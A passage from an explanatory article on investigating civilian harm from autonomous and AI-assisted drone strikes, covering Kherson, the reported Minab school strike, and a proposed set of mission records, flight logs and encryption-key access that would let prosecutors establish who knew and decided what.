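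Knowledge can also be divided among so many people that nobody knows enough to foresee the harm. One engineer may know that the drone can't detect walls. The planner knows that the station is open, and the crew can see from the route that the drone will pass an apartment building. If they had shared what they knew, somebody might have objected. Criminal law judges each of them on what he or she knew, not on what they knew collectively. Commercial components make this worse, because some of the people with relevant knowledge work for companies that have never heard of the mission.

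Autonomy also removes a kind of evidence that piloted drones produce in abundance. Human Rights Watch investigated Russian quadcopter attacks in Kherson, where the city authorities counted at least 30 civilians killed and 483 injured between May and mid-December 2024. The victims included people cycling, walking or travelling to work. A quadcopter pilot watches live video, so the footage can show that he saw a cyclist and attacked anyway. A silent Molniya sends no video, so there may be no footage to show what its crew knew, even if they knew exactly what it would hit.

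### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. By Iranian accounts it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The *New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found US forces responsible. They had been attacking a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base using outdated targeting data, and the school building had once belonged to the base.

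The reported findings don't establish that AI was to blame, though many commentators blamed it because American forces were using AI-supported targeting software in the campaign. Old data can lead to a wrongful strike as easily through an officer's paper file as through a program that ranks targets. Software might have moved the entry through the system too quickly for anyone to check it, or it might have played no part. An investigator would need that one target's history to tell which happened, including when someone last looked at a picture of the building and who or what proposed it as a target.

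In Minab, the army that carried out the strike is investigating itself. It has access to its own files, but outsiders depend on what it releases. In Zaporizhzhia, the investigators have the weapon but no access to the people who sent it.

### Records that would make an investigation possible

A one-way drone usually destroys its own memory, so the most important records, which would be simple to make, have to exist before launch and stay with the unit.

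| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Target file, with sources and the date of the last check | Why did planners think this station was military? |
| Order, with the name of the officer who approved it | Who decided, and when? |
| Copy of the mission loaded onto the drone | Which place, route and object types did people choose? |
| Software version and its test results | Did the unit know how this version fails? |
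| Serial numbers of the drone and its computer | Which wreck belongs to which mission? |
| Reports of earlier civilian harm | Had anyone warned the commander? |

The fifth entry would solve the main factual problem in Zaporizhzhia, where it is unclear which computer came from which drone. Units could also give an office outside the brigade a digital fingerprint of the mission file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. An officer could then not secretly alter the record to make it look better after a bad strike.

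A flight log would add a record of what happened in the air. If a drone saved its position ten times a second in entries of 100 bytes, an hour's flight would take 3.6 megabytes. One compressed picture a second for the last minute might add another six. A terabyte disk costing less than a guidance kit could hold about 100,000 such flights, so limited storage doesn't justify failing to keep logs. Recovering the log is harder, because a drone that keeps radio silence can't send it, and the enemy may end up with a memory card left in the wreckage.

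Encryption would protect the card, but it would also have kept Ukrainian investigators out of the Russian modules. If an army encrypts its drones for good military reasons, only that army can explain their mistakes. It should have to give the key to its own prosecutors or to an international court when civilians die.

Ukraine already keeps some of these records in Delta, in Mission Control and in the videos that units upload to earn points. Together they might show who reported a target and which unit attacked it. There is no public evidence that they also include the software version, the list of object types or the name of the person who approved a drone to choose its own target. It is also unclear whether a prosecutor can open them without the army's consent.

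Russia's practice is unknown. Its petrol-station announcements imply that somebody counts the strikes, so at least part of a record probably exists in Moscow. No army has publicly said that it keeps the full set of records for drones with onboard AI. Ukraine could be the first with little extra work, since its units already log their missions and the defence ministry could make the missing entries a condition for earning points.
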